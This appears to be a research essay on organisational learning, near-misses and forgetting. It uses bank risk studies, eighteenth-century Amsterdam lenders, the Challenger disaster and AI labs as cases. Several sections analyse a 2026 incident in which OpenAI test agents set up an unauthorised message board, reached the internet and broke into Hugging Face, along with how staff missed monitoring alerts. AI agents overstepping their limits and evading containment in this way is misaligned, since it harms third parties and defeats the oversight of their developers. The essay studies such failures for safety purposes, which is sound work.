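These explanations can all be true at once. The earthquake study is strong evidence that banks sometimes learn from experience, but nobody has measured how much of the caution reported in the 2015 paper comes from learning and how much from supervisors or survival.

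### How a firm can learn and still be the riskiest

Yu presents the finding about survivors as contrary to the finding that banks hurt in 1998 were hurt again in 2008. A simple model shows how both can be true:

*risk now = trait − k × past loss + noise*

- *Risk now* is the percentage of its value that a firm would lose if a typical crisis struck today.
- *Trait* is the risk the firm would take if it had never had a loss. It reflects lasting features such as its business model and culture, and in this model it never changes.
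- *Past loss* is the percentage of its value that the firm lost in the last crisis.
- *k* is the strength of learning. If *k* is 0, losses teach the firm nothing. If *k* is 0.3, each 10 points of past loss lead the firm to cut its risk by 3 points.
- *Noise* is everything temporary, including luck.

The learning hypothesis, in its simplest form, is that *k* is above zero. The business model hypothesis is that traits differ a lot between firms, and both hypotheses can be true in the model.

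Now take two firms, A and B, where A has the higher trait and the larger past loss. Ignoring noise, A becomes the safer of the two only if

*k × (A's loss − B's loss) > A's trait − B's trait*

A becomes safer than B only if the extra learning from A's larger loss outweighs the original difference between them. This cannot happen if each firm's loss was proportional to its trait, because both firms then cut their risk by the same percentage, and A stays riskier than B unless both cut it to zero. A must have lost more than its trait alone would explain, for example because its largest borrower happened to go bankrupt.

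Here are five invented firms with *k* set at 0.3 and noise at zero. Their losses in the first crisis depended partly on luck.

| Firm | Trait (risk before the first crisis) | Loss in the first crisis | Cut in risk (0.3 × loss) | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 9 | 31 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 6 | 24 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every firm that lost money cut its risk, and the firms that lost most cut it most. Firm A now takes 30% less risk than before, but the firms still rank in the same order, from A as the riskiest to E as the safest.

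Suppose a second crisis arrives and each firm loses exactly the percentage in the last column. A regression like the one in the 1998 study will show that each extra point lost in the first crisis goes with about 0.51 extra points lost in the second. If the firms had learned nothing, they would have lost 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the figure would have been about 0.81. Learning reduced the figure by more than a third, but a researcher who sees only the 0.51 could easily conclude that the firms had learned nothing.

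A second researcher who compares each firm's risk before and after the first crisis will find that losses make firms more cautious, and both researchers' measurements will be correct.

If learning were stronger, with *k* above 0.5, A would become safer than B. With *k* above 0.8, it would be safer even than E, which never lost anything. A and B end up only 4 points apart, so a little bad luck at B could also make A look safer for a year.

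The model fully reconciles the two bank studies if banks that survived being undercapitalised became safer than they used to be. If they also became safer than banks that had never been undercapitalised, ordinary learning in the model isn't enough to explain the difference. Either their learning was very strong, or they had become undercapitalised mainly through bad luck, or the most dangerous banks had already failed.

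The two studies may also describe different banks and different shocks. Repeated losses after 1998 were concentrated among the larger listed banks, whereas Call Reports come mostly from small banks, so the banks that became more cautious may rarely have been the ones with repeated losses. A bank may also learn more from running out of capital than from a few bad months on the stock market.

### Ranking firms and measuring change

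Showing that one organisation is riskier than another takes different evidence from showing that either has changed. An insurer deciding which of five firms should pay the highest premium needs to rank them by risk. In the example, it should charge A the most, even if A has reformed. A regulator deciding whether a painful penalty made A more careful needs to know how A has changed, which the ranking doesn't show.

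An observer can rank firms only by measuring them all in the same way at about the same time, but has to compare a firm with its own past to see whether it has changed. That comparison can mislead. A firm's worst year is usually partly the result of bad luck, which tends not to repeat, so the following year will probably look better even if the firm has changed nothing. The whole industry may also have become more careful.

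A better test compares the firm's change with the change at a similar firm that had no such loss. Jin and colleagues did this for banks' accounting by matching banks that had been through bad times with similar banks that had not. This is much harder with frontier AI labs because there are only a dozen or so, and after a serious incident at one, there may be no similar lab to compare it with.

If OpenAI's monitoring rule is still in full force in 2028, that will be good evidence that the company has changed, particularly if labs that had no incident like the one in July 2026 have not adopted a similar rule. It will not show that OpenAI is safer than a lab that monitored its models all along.

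## When a near-miss is read as a warning and when as reassurance

The banks that later took less risk had come close to failing. An AI lab's incidents are seldom that dangerous to the lab itself, so it matters that some people become more careful after an event that could have hurt them but didn't, while others become bolder.

### Lenders who nearly lost money in 1772

*Leverage and Beliefs* (Koudijs and Voth, 2016) studies loans that wealthy people in eighteenth-century Amsterdam made to speculators, with shares as security. A lender protected himself with a haircut, the part of the shares' value that he would not lend against. With a 20% haircut, shares worth 100 guilders secured a loan of 80, and the lender was safe unless the shares lost more than a fifth of their value. If the price fell by less than that, the borrower had to put up more security, and if he couldn't, the lender could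 sell the shares.

In 1771 a syndicate led by the Van Seppenwolde brothers borrowed to buy stock in the British East India Company, betting that the price would recover. It came to hold almost 6% of the company's stock. The price kept falling, and just after Christmas 1772 the syndicate went bankrupt, along with two banks that had backed it. Its lenders had to sell the shares in a falling market, which took many of them weeks. None of them lost money, but by the time they sold, many had only 2% or 3% of the shares' value to spare.

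The newspapers covered all this, so the whole market knew about it. Koudijs and Voth could therefore compare the syndicate's lenders (the exposed lenders) with others who knew the same facts but had had nothing at stake. They collected 424 loan contracts from notaries' records for 1770 to 1775 and calculated the haircut on each new loan. These are the averages for loans against East India stock:

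| Lenders | Haircut before Christmas 1772 | Haircut afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the syndicate | 20.7% | 26.1% | +5.4 points |
| Not exposed | 21.1% | 19.3% | −1.8 points |

Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever affected both groups, such as the fall in the share price. That leaves a difference of about 7 percentage points, a third of the original haircut. With a loan from an exposed lender, a speculator with 1,000 guilders of his own could buy about 4,800 guilders' worth of shares before and about 3,800 afterwards.

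The exposed lenders did not charge more interest to make up for the risk. Those who stayed in the market cut their average lending by 37%, compared with 24% for the other lenders who stayed. The amount a lender had at stake made no measurable difference to his haircuts, so having been in danger at all seems to have mattered more than the size of the possible loss.

To check whether the exposed lenders had riskier customers, Koudijs and Voth looked at three borrowers who took loans from both groups after the crisis. On average, the exposed lenders asked the same borrower for a haircut about 5 points higher, although one of the three got identical terms from both. Loss of wealth can't explain the change either, because nobody had lost any.

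The exposed lenders may still have learned something that newspaper readers did not, such as how hard it was to find a buyer in January 1773, so some of their caution may have come from better information and not from fright. The evidence is also thin, because exposed lenders made only 41 new loans after the crisis and the others made 15. The difference between the groups seems to have largely disappeared within two years, though the estimate is imprecise because so few of the loans came late in the period. By contrast, the banks Bouwman and Malmendier studied were still taking less risk after 10 to 25 years.

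Nearly all these loans went directly from one person to another, so the lender who had spent January wondering whether he would get his money back also set the terms of the next loan. In a company, the person frightened by a near-miss is often not the one who decides how much risk to take next.

### Experiments in which near-misses reassured people

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations learn less from near-misses than from failures because they count near-misses as successes. In their first study, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a space project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, but clearly differently after a failure. If an organisation rates its staff this way, a lucky manager has little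 reason to change, and more senior managers have little reason to ask questions.

In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on past failures and asked them to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. One group also read a paragraph about near-misses, and that group was more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate from the figures. The near-misses made the danger feel smaller without improving people's understanding of it.

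Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin explained in 2012 why near-misses don't always have this effect. They ran experiments about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take more risk, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions.

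The researchers call a near-miss *resilient* if it seems to show that things held up, and *vulnerable* if it shows how close they came to failing. Suppose a hurricane passes over a house and leaves it undamaged. The owner may conclude that the house can withstand a hurricane. But if a tree fell where the family car is usually parked, the owner may think about who could have been in it. The house is undamaged in both cases, and the next hurricane is equally likely. People with very different levels of expertise in the hazard showed this pattern, so hiring experts may not prevent the mistake.

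Participants in an experiment lose nothing by choosing badly, so Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the same pattern in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 (*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, 2016). They followed each airline over time, which helps to separate learning from lasting differences between airlines. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

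### How the same event can raise or lower an estimate of risk

Feeling safer after a near-miss is sometimes reasonable. Whether it is depends on what people record about the event, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company tests AI models behind two barriers, and staff think the setup is equally likely to be sound or shoddy. A model gets past the inner barrier in 2% of tests if the setup is sound and in 40% if it is shoddy. Either way, the outer barrier stops nine out of ten models that reach it. The chance of a full escape in the next test is therefore 0.2% if the setup is sound and 4% if it is shoddy, which averages 2.1%.

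Now a model gets past the inner barrier and the outer one holds. Because the two possibilities started out equally likely, Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence gives

*chance the setup is sound = P(evidence if sound) ÷ [P(evidence if sound) + P(evidence if shoddy)]*

If staff record only that no model escaped, they learn almost nothing about whether their setup is sound, because that happens in 99.8% of tests in a sound setup and 96% in a shoddy one. If they record that the inner barrier failed and the outer one held, they should be fairly sure that the setup is shoddy, because that happens in 1.8% of tests in a sound setup and 36% in a shoddy one.

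| What staff record | Chance that the setup is sound | Chance of a full escape in the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 2.1% |
| One test without an escape | 51% | 2.1% |
| Ten tests without an escape | 60% | 1.7% |
| One test in which only the outer barrier held | 5% | 3.8% |
| Ten tests in which only the outer barrier held | almost 0% | 4.0% |

Staff who log ten near-misses as ten uneventful tests will lower their estimate of the risk from 2.1% to 1.7%, when they should almost double it. Their arithmetic will be correct, but they will have left out the evidence that mattered, which is that each test nearly ended in an incident.

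The example assumes that staff already know how strong the outer barrier is. If they don't, each time it holds is some evidence that it is strong, which justifies some reassurance. But this applies only if the barrier stopped the model. If the model ran out of time or a server crashed, its failure to escape isn't evidence of the barrier's strength.

In Amsterdam the safeguard, a haircut of about 20%, did protect every lender in the syndicate, and they could have concluded that it was enough. They asked for a larger one anyway, perhaps because each could see in guilders how little had been left over. A lab has no such figure after a test, and its staff can easily disagree about how near the miss was.

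Of these studies, the 2012 experiments bear most directly on interpretation, because they varied how people saw the near-miss. The Amsterdam study is better evidence of how people react when they have something to lose, because the lenders were using their own money. It cannot show whether a company's employees react the same way when the money belongs to someone else or the victim is someone else.

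### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

An organisation that misreads one near-miss may correct the mistake after the next one, or it may get used to near-misses. *Normalisation of deviance* is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986.

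Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. In the years before the Challenger accident, engineers found after several flights that the gas had eroded the rings, and they reported this openly. But each time the shuttle returned safely, the people responsible took the flight as further evidence that the erosion was tolerable. Staff make the same mistake when they log ten breaches as ten tests in which nothing went wrong.

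In a teleconference with NASA on 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the rings would fail in the cold. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its managers challenged the advice. Morton Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

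Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening those who objected had to show that it was unsafe, and they couldn't because they had little experience of such cold launches. Vaughan thought that years of accepting erosion had led the managers to sincerely believe the launch was safe, and that they had not knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. This makes the problem harder to fix, because new managers would have had the same records and the same schedule.

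*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) stresses instead that some people across NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, but the organisation never put their knowledge together. The paper also describes how Boeing defended a new system on its 737 MAX-8 airliner by citing the system's good record on a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. AI labs can make the same mistake when they trust a test environment because it has held weaker models.

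### Does the idea fit AI labs?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that labs are drifting as NASA did. They studied Challenger, the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in 1979 and the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and describe four mechanisms:

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who want to slow down have to prove their case.
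- *False assurance from prior success* means taking the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps knowledge of a danger inside the team that found it. Nobody needs to hide anything, because dividing the work between teams is enough.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* happens when a regulator comes to rely on the company it regulates. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that America's aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

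The first two apply readily to AI. The labs race each other, and when a model passes its tests and causes no trouble in use, it is harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. The fourth fits less well, because oversight can erode only where it was once strong, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic. A lab that writes and enforces its own safety framework has had a conflict of interest from the beginning.

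A bigger weakness is that all three of their historical cases ended in disaster. Other organisations have had tight schedules and long runs of success without one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways. This suggests the mechanisms are common, but if they are present in every industry, including those that run safely on most days, finding them at an AI lab does not show how much danger the lab is in.

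Most of their evidence about labs is also general, such as the departures of safety researchers who said that products had come first. Showing that a particular lab has normalised deviance would require evidence of a standard the lab once kept, breaches its staff knew about, and later decisions that treated such breaches as acceptable. Few labs publish enough for anyone to check this, but OpenAI did in its account of the summer of 2026.

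### The warning signs before the Hugging Face incident

The models involved were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws, and in trying to complete it they communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to set out what its staff knew, and when:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
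|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | An internal service went down, and responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level | They took it offline, fixed the known faults and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
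| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert showed unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, connected the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The worst of the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the team first noticed something wrong. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

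The decision on 27 June to let the test continue most resembles the ones that NASA made about the O-rings. Responders had looked into the alert and knew that agents were using an internal service both to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. One plausible reason they let the test continue is that it was about hacking, so an alert that would cause panic in an accounts department may have seemed unremarkable. The on-call staff may have thought the model was going too far in doing its task, when it had in fact stopped doing the task.

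Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, letting the test continue was a more understandable mistake than it looks now, because stopping every flagged test would have halted the work. People can easily pick out the signals that mattered once they know the outcome. But the responders on 27 June had established that agents had crossed a boundary.

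Staff responded more seriously on 5 July. Besides repairing the service, they opened a security incident and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These steps were sensible and dealt with the fault staff had found. But rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the agents' message board, which was the most visible sign of the wider problem. By 8 July the agents had set up another.

Responders also discovered the activity by luck. The agents had used the service so heavily that it crashed, and the crash led responders to the intrusion. No barrier had stopped the agents. In the terms of the 2012 experiments, this was a vulnerable near-miss, and a good reason to ask what the same agents would have done if the service had stayed up. Resuming the tests two days later made sense only if the danger came from the particular fault that staff had fixed.

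Another clue was that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. The experts who built the test had suspected that a few might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks the agents had discussed on their message board were among those 198. Staff could have known beforehand that many tasks were unsolved, but not what the models would do about them.

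### Why the signals did not reach the people deciding

OpenAI's explanation is mainly about communication. It says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the July outage. It also says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. For example, someone trained to look for intruders will ask how the agents got in, while someone who studies model behaviour will ask why they did it. In May and June, OpenAI had no clear rule about which of these people had to hear about an event like this, or who could stop a test.

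This is close to what Barkett and colleagues mean by structural secrecy. The most important difference from the Amsterdam case is that the person who had the near-miss there also made the next decision. At OpenAI, one team saw the behaviour in May, on-call staff investigated it in June, and other people decided in July that testing could resume.

But a barrier between research and security staff cannot be the whole explanation. The incident responders who investigated the June alert had found the message board themselves a week before the outage, yet the information did not reach the leaders of incident response. The two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August also differ on how bad this was. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says that they "should have".

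A report in the New York Times raises a more serious doubt. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), a post by a prominent critic of the AI industry, reproduces the report's opening. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper had seen the messages, so the exchange is well supported, but the claim that no extra security followed rests on the employees' word.

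The emails warned about missing monitoring, not a particular event, so they don't contradict OpenAI's account of the message board, but they do suggest a different cause. The company needs better rules for passing warnings upwards if executives did not know about a danger, but if they knew that monitoring was weak and chose to keep to the schedule, they would only have learned sooner about a risk they were already prepared to accept.

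More monitoring alone would not have been enough either. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and staff decided to carry on. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but staff had no rule that made stopping the default. OpenAI has since written one. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof from the Challenger launch, when the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove their case.

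### Whether OpenAI had normalised deviance

The events only partly fit Vaughan's idea. OpenAI's standard was that these tests should not have open access to the internet. On 27 June, staff knew of a breach of the boundaries around a test and let the test continue. The comparison with the O-rings would be close if they had done this month after month and had come to describe such breaches as ordinary.

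But the whole sequence took about six weeks, and on 5 July staff treated the compromised service as a security incident. NASA's managers saw the evidence of erosion flight after flight and came to accept it, whereas OpenAI's leaders seem not to have seen the evidence together until late July. For most of the period, it is more accurate to say that different people had seen different parts of the warning. The exchange reported by the New York Times looks more like normalisation, because it suggests that executives had come to accept testing with little monitoring to keep to a release date.

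OpenAI's interpretation of the events kept changing after it understood what had happened. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later as a misalignment problem, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want. The explanation for the early July outage had changed in a similar way, from an overloaded service to a compromised one.

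Each reading called for a different fix. An overloaded service needs more capacity, and a compromised one needs better security, which is the fix OpenAI made in early July. But if models try to get around any obstacle to a solution, better security will work only until a model finds a flaw that nobody else has noticed, so the company also has to change how it trains them.

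## Where an organisation keeps its memory and how it fades

OpenAI's revised understanding of the July break-in can affect a decision in 2028 only if it survives somewhere in the company until then. It could survive in the people who dealt with the incident, in written rules, in a team that can stop other teams' work, in software that checks every run, or in the files. Each loses lessons in a different way. For example, an engineer may resign, and a rule can stay in the handbook for years after staff have stopped following it.

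### People who have been through it

People learn from an incident by living through it, and much of what they learn is judgement they would struggle to write down. A loan officer who has watched a certain kind of borrower go bankrupt feels uneasy when meeting a similar one. Bank executives provide some of the best evidence that such lessons last, because researchers can look up where they worked before.

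Cole, Garcia-Feijoo and Hernandez (2024), in *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk*, traced the careers of 658 chief executives at 497 American commercial banks from 1992 to 2022. They looked for those who had worked at a distressed bank before becoming chief executive. A bank counted as distressed in any year when it was in the worst tenth for capital ratio, share return or change in operating cash flow.

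Banks run by these executives held more cash, with a liquidity ratio about 20% higher at the average bank. Their ratio of Tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses first, was about 7% higher. These are proportional differences, so a bank with a capital ratio of 12% would instead have about 12.8%. Leverage was only 1% lower. Recent bad experiences had more influence than distant ones, and good experiences had no measurable influence.

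Cole and colleagues tested whether cautious banks simply hire cautious people by looking at cases where the previous chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired as planned. When someone who had been through distress replaced someone who had not, the bank's capital and liquidity rose. This makes it more likely that the executives caused the change, but the board still chose the successor and may have wanted someone careful.

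Yu instead measured experience by how badly banks failed in the states where 301 future chief executives worked between 1985 and 1990. Executives with one standard deviation more exposure ran banks whose loan write-offs in 1999–2009 were lower by about a fifth of the average. Their banks also held more liquid assets and were slightly less likely to fail, but grew just as fast. Cole and colleagues found that experience of the same crisis no longer had a reliable effect once they allowed for other bad experiences. Their data run to 2022, more than thirty years after the crisis, so its influence may have worn off by then.

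Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau studied chief executives who had lived through deadly natural disasters early in life. According to Cole and colleagues' summary, those who had seen extremely bad consequences ran their companies conservatively, while those who had escaped them took more risk. The near-miss experiments found a similar difference. An engineer who remembers July 2026 as a bad month that turned out fine may therefore take more risks in 2028 than a colleague who joined later.

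A company loses what its employees have learned when they leave. *The Gordon Gekko Effect* (Lo, 2016) describes how this happened on Wall Street, using fieldwork by the anthropologist Karen Ho. From the 1980s, investment banks recruited heavily from Harvard and Princeton. As these recruits rose and older staff left, the new generation knew the older Wall Street only second-hand.

### Lending as the last bust recedes

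Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, proposed that something similar makes banks lend too freely in booms. Loan officers learn most when their own loans go bad, because they can see which borrowers, contracts and checks failed. Then some of them leave or are promoted, the bank hires newcomers who have never seen a bust, and the rest get out of practice. After enough good years, the officers can no longer easily tell a weak borrower from a sound one.

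Berger and Udell tested this on more than 200,000 yearly records of American banks' commercial lending from 1980 to 2000. They dated each bank's last bust to the year, out of the latest eleven, when its reserve for bad loans was largest relative to its lending. Growth in the bank's business lending rose by about 0.53 percentage points with each year after the bust. After five years it was about 2.65 points higher, a big difference when average growth was 6.5%.

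This happened in both the 1980s and the 1990s, and at banks of every size. It also held when Berger and Udell controlled for whatever affected all banks in the same year, so a national boom cannot be the whole explanation. The interest premium that small banks charged for risk also fell by about a quarter of a percentage point over five years, while that of large banks hardly changed.

A bank that has recovered from a bust can lend more without being careless, however, because it has more money to lend and customers to win back. Berger and Udell allowed for each bank's capital, profits and problem loans, and for local demand. But they had no data on who worked at each bank, so they didn't observe the loss of experienced loan officers that they use to explain the pattern.

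Their result and Bouwman and Malmendier's finding that banks which survived a shortage of capital took less risk long afterwards can both be true, because a bank can relax a little every year and still be more careful than it was before its crisis. The two studies also concern different experiences. Every bank has a worst year out of eleven, and for many that year was probably mild, whereas running short of capital threatens a bank's existence.

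### Written rules

A written rule lets people act on a lesson they never learned themselves, and safety frameworks can do this for a lab. Staff at OpenAI who saw the preliminary evidence about Astra didn't need to have lived through an earlier scare to know that the company had promised to pause.

Managers can revise a rule, as labs have revised their frameworks, but staff can also forget the lesson while the rule stays the same. From 1990 to 2000, the Federal Reserve regularly asked senior managers at large banks whether they had changed their lending standards. Berger and Udell analysed 2,338 of the answers, and 85% reported no change. Managers were no more likely to report looser standards as more time passed since the last bust, even though their banks were lending more.

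Perhaps the managers didn't know that their loan officers had become worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones, or knew and were trying to compensate. They may also have been reluctant to admit it to a regulator, a problem earlier researchers suspected in an older version of the survey. If the managers didn't know, a bank's official standards can stay the same while its staff get worse at applying them.

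OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly show the alert to be false. The rule could weaken over time. Someone who remembers the alert of 27 June 2026 will probably demand good evidence that a new alert is false before letting a test continue, but someone who has since dealt with two hundred false alarms may need much less convincing and will still believe they are following the rule.

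### Teams with the power to stop work

A company can also give the job of remembering to a team. Banks, for example, have loan review departments that check loan officers' work. Reviewers have no deal to close or customer to please, so they should find it easier than loan officers to say no. Yu cites research by Ellul and Yerramilli on how risk management departments and chief risk officers affect bank performance.

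But according to Berger and Udell, reviewers judge a loan officer largely by how that officer's past loans turned out, and few loans go bad in a long boom. Reviewers therefore have the least evidence just when loan officers are getting worse. Shareholders and regulators have the same problem, and they know even less about the borrowers.

Senior managers could make up for this with cruder limits, such as letting each officer approve only smaller loans. That would drive away good customers along with bad ones, and the bank would report lower profits than its rivals. Berger and Udell suggest that a bank can be better off letting standards slip and learning in the next bust which of its officers are good.

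A lab's safety team has a similar problem after two years without a serious incident. It has no recent failure to point to when it asks for a delay, and this may be partly because it did its job well. The team also needs formal authority. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring, as the New York Times reported, knew about the danger but could not stop the tests.

Such a team can grow quickly. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic moved product engineers into security and related work, but it could move them back just as quickly.

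### Tools and automatic checks

Deaths on American roads fell over forty years even though many more people drove, and drove much further. Lo attributes this to better cars and highways, enforcement of speed limits and the stigma of drunk driving, and argues that people's appetite for risk is as strong as ever. A crash barrier protects drivers who have never heard of the accident that led engineers to install it.

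The automated monitoring that OpenAI required in August 2026 could protect a lab in the same way. It depends less on individual employees than any other place where a lab can keep a lesson. Once engineers have built a check into the training system, it runs whether or not anybody remembers what happened in July, and it works as well on a newcomer's experiment as on a veteran's.

The monitor still depends somewhat on staff. They have to respond to its alerts, and in June 2026 they looked into one and let the test continue. Someone also has to update the monitor as models change, because a tool built to detect the tricks of one generation of models may miss those of the next. If staff come to rely on the tool, they may get out of practice at noticing trouble themselves, as loan officers do in a boom.

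Management can also turn a monitor off, or save computing power by applying it to fewer runs. Nobody outside the company would necessarily notice.

### Records

Incident reports, logs and emails can preserve details that people forget, but somebody has to write them down and somebody else has to read them later. Organisations also tend to write down more when an event ends badly. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but came home safely, and NASA investigated little. The next year the same kind of event destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed seven astronauts. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. NASA could have learned much of this from the Atlantis flight a year earlier.

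A repair can also destroy a record, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when it wiped the agents' message board.

Malmendier's work on experience suggests that reading even a complete record of an incident influences people less than living through it. A new engineer who reads OpenAI's technical report will know more facts about the break-in than many people who were at the company that summer, but she may be less willing than they are to delay a release because of it.

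### How fast a lesson fades

Researchers usually model organisational memory as a stock of knowledge that shrinks by a fixed share each period and grows with new experience:

*K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + E(t)*

Here *K(t)* is the knowledge the organisation has in month *t*, *λ* is the share of last month's knowledge that it retains, and *E(t)* is what it learns during the month. If *λ* is 0.95 and nothing new happens, 100 units of knowledge become 95 after one month and about 90 after two. The half-life, the time it takes to lose half the stock, is

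*ln(0.5) ÷ ln(λ) = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 13.5 months*

A lab that retained 95% a month would have about 29% of what it learned in July 2026 left by July 2028. Small differences in the monthly rate have large effects over two years:

| Retained each month | Half-life | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 months | 79% |
| 98% | 34 months | 62% |
| 95% | 13.5 months | 29% |
| 90% | 6.6 months | 8% |

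New experience offsets the loss. If regular drills add 2 units a month and the lab retains 95% of its stock each month, the stock settles at 40 units, where monthly losses equal gains. Starting from 100, the lab would have about 57 units left after two years, instead of the 29 it would have without drills. Without drills, it would need another incident to rebuild its memory.

Madsen and Desai estimated how much organisations that launch rockets retain of what they learn, using data on more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. According to strategy+business, organisations retained 89% of what they learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they learned from a success. At those rates, they would take almost six years to lose half the knowledge from a failure,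 and less than eight months to lose half the knowledge from a success. Knowledge from failures may last longer partly because failures lead organisations to investigate, write down the causes and hold someone responsible.

The rocket figures may not be reliable, however. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a flaw in the standard method, and they list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used it. The method predicts each outcome from the number of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied it to simulated data in which failures happened at random and nobody learned anything. It produced results that looked statistically significant close to half the time, when the rate should be about 5%.

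This happens because every run of successes ends in a failure, so the failure always comes when the run's count of successes is highest. Successes therefore seem to raise the chance of failure. Past failures then have to seem to lower it to offset this, which looks like learning.

Bennett and Snyder didn't reanalyse the rocket data, and they note that extra controls can reduce the problem. But when they used a better method to study liver transplants, testing how one operation's outcome affected the next few, they found little evidence that surgeons learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, one failure made another more likely. The rocket study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that failures teach lasting lessons.

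Other research supports the simpler claim that organisations forget. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* analysed 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the gains from them. David and Brachet compared two causes of forgetting at ambulance companies in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*. They found that staff turnover had twice as large an effect as the fading skills of those who stayed. If labs are similar, training existing staff would address only about a third of the problem.

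The formula also makes forgetting look smoother than it is. People often leave in groups, for example after a reorganisation. A monitoring tool may retain everything for three years, then nothing once someone turns it off.

### When caution fades without anyone forgetting

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) that organisations alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. A serious error draws their attention to safety. As its effect weakens, their attention returns to the other goals, which leads to the next error. They developed the idea from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and then tested it on drug companies.

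UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of 146 drug companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Afterwards, these companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but their caution declined over time. Polidoro said that not one data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at innovation and safety at the same time.

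These are indirect measures of caution. A regulator may demand more trials after an error, and a company busy with trials may have less time for new inventions. When the trials stop, the company may have become less cautious, or the regulator may be satisfied.

The researchers blame the decline on staff turnover, complacency, reorganisations, changes of culture, new executives and pressure from investors. Only some of these involve a loss of knowledge. A new chief executive, for example, could know all about the last incident and still decide that the company has become too slow.

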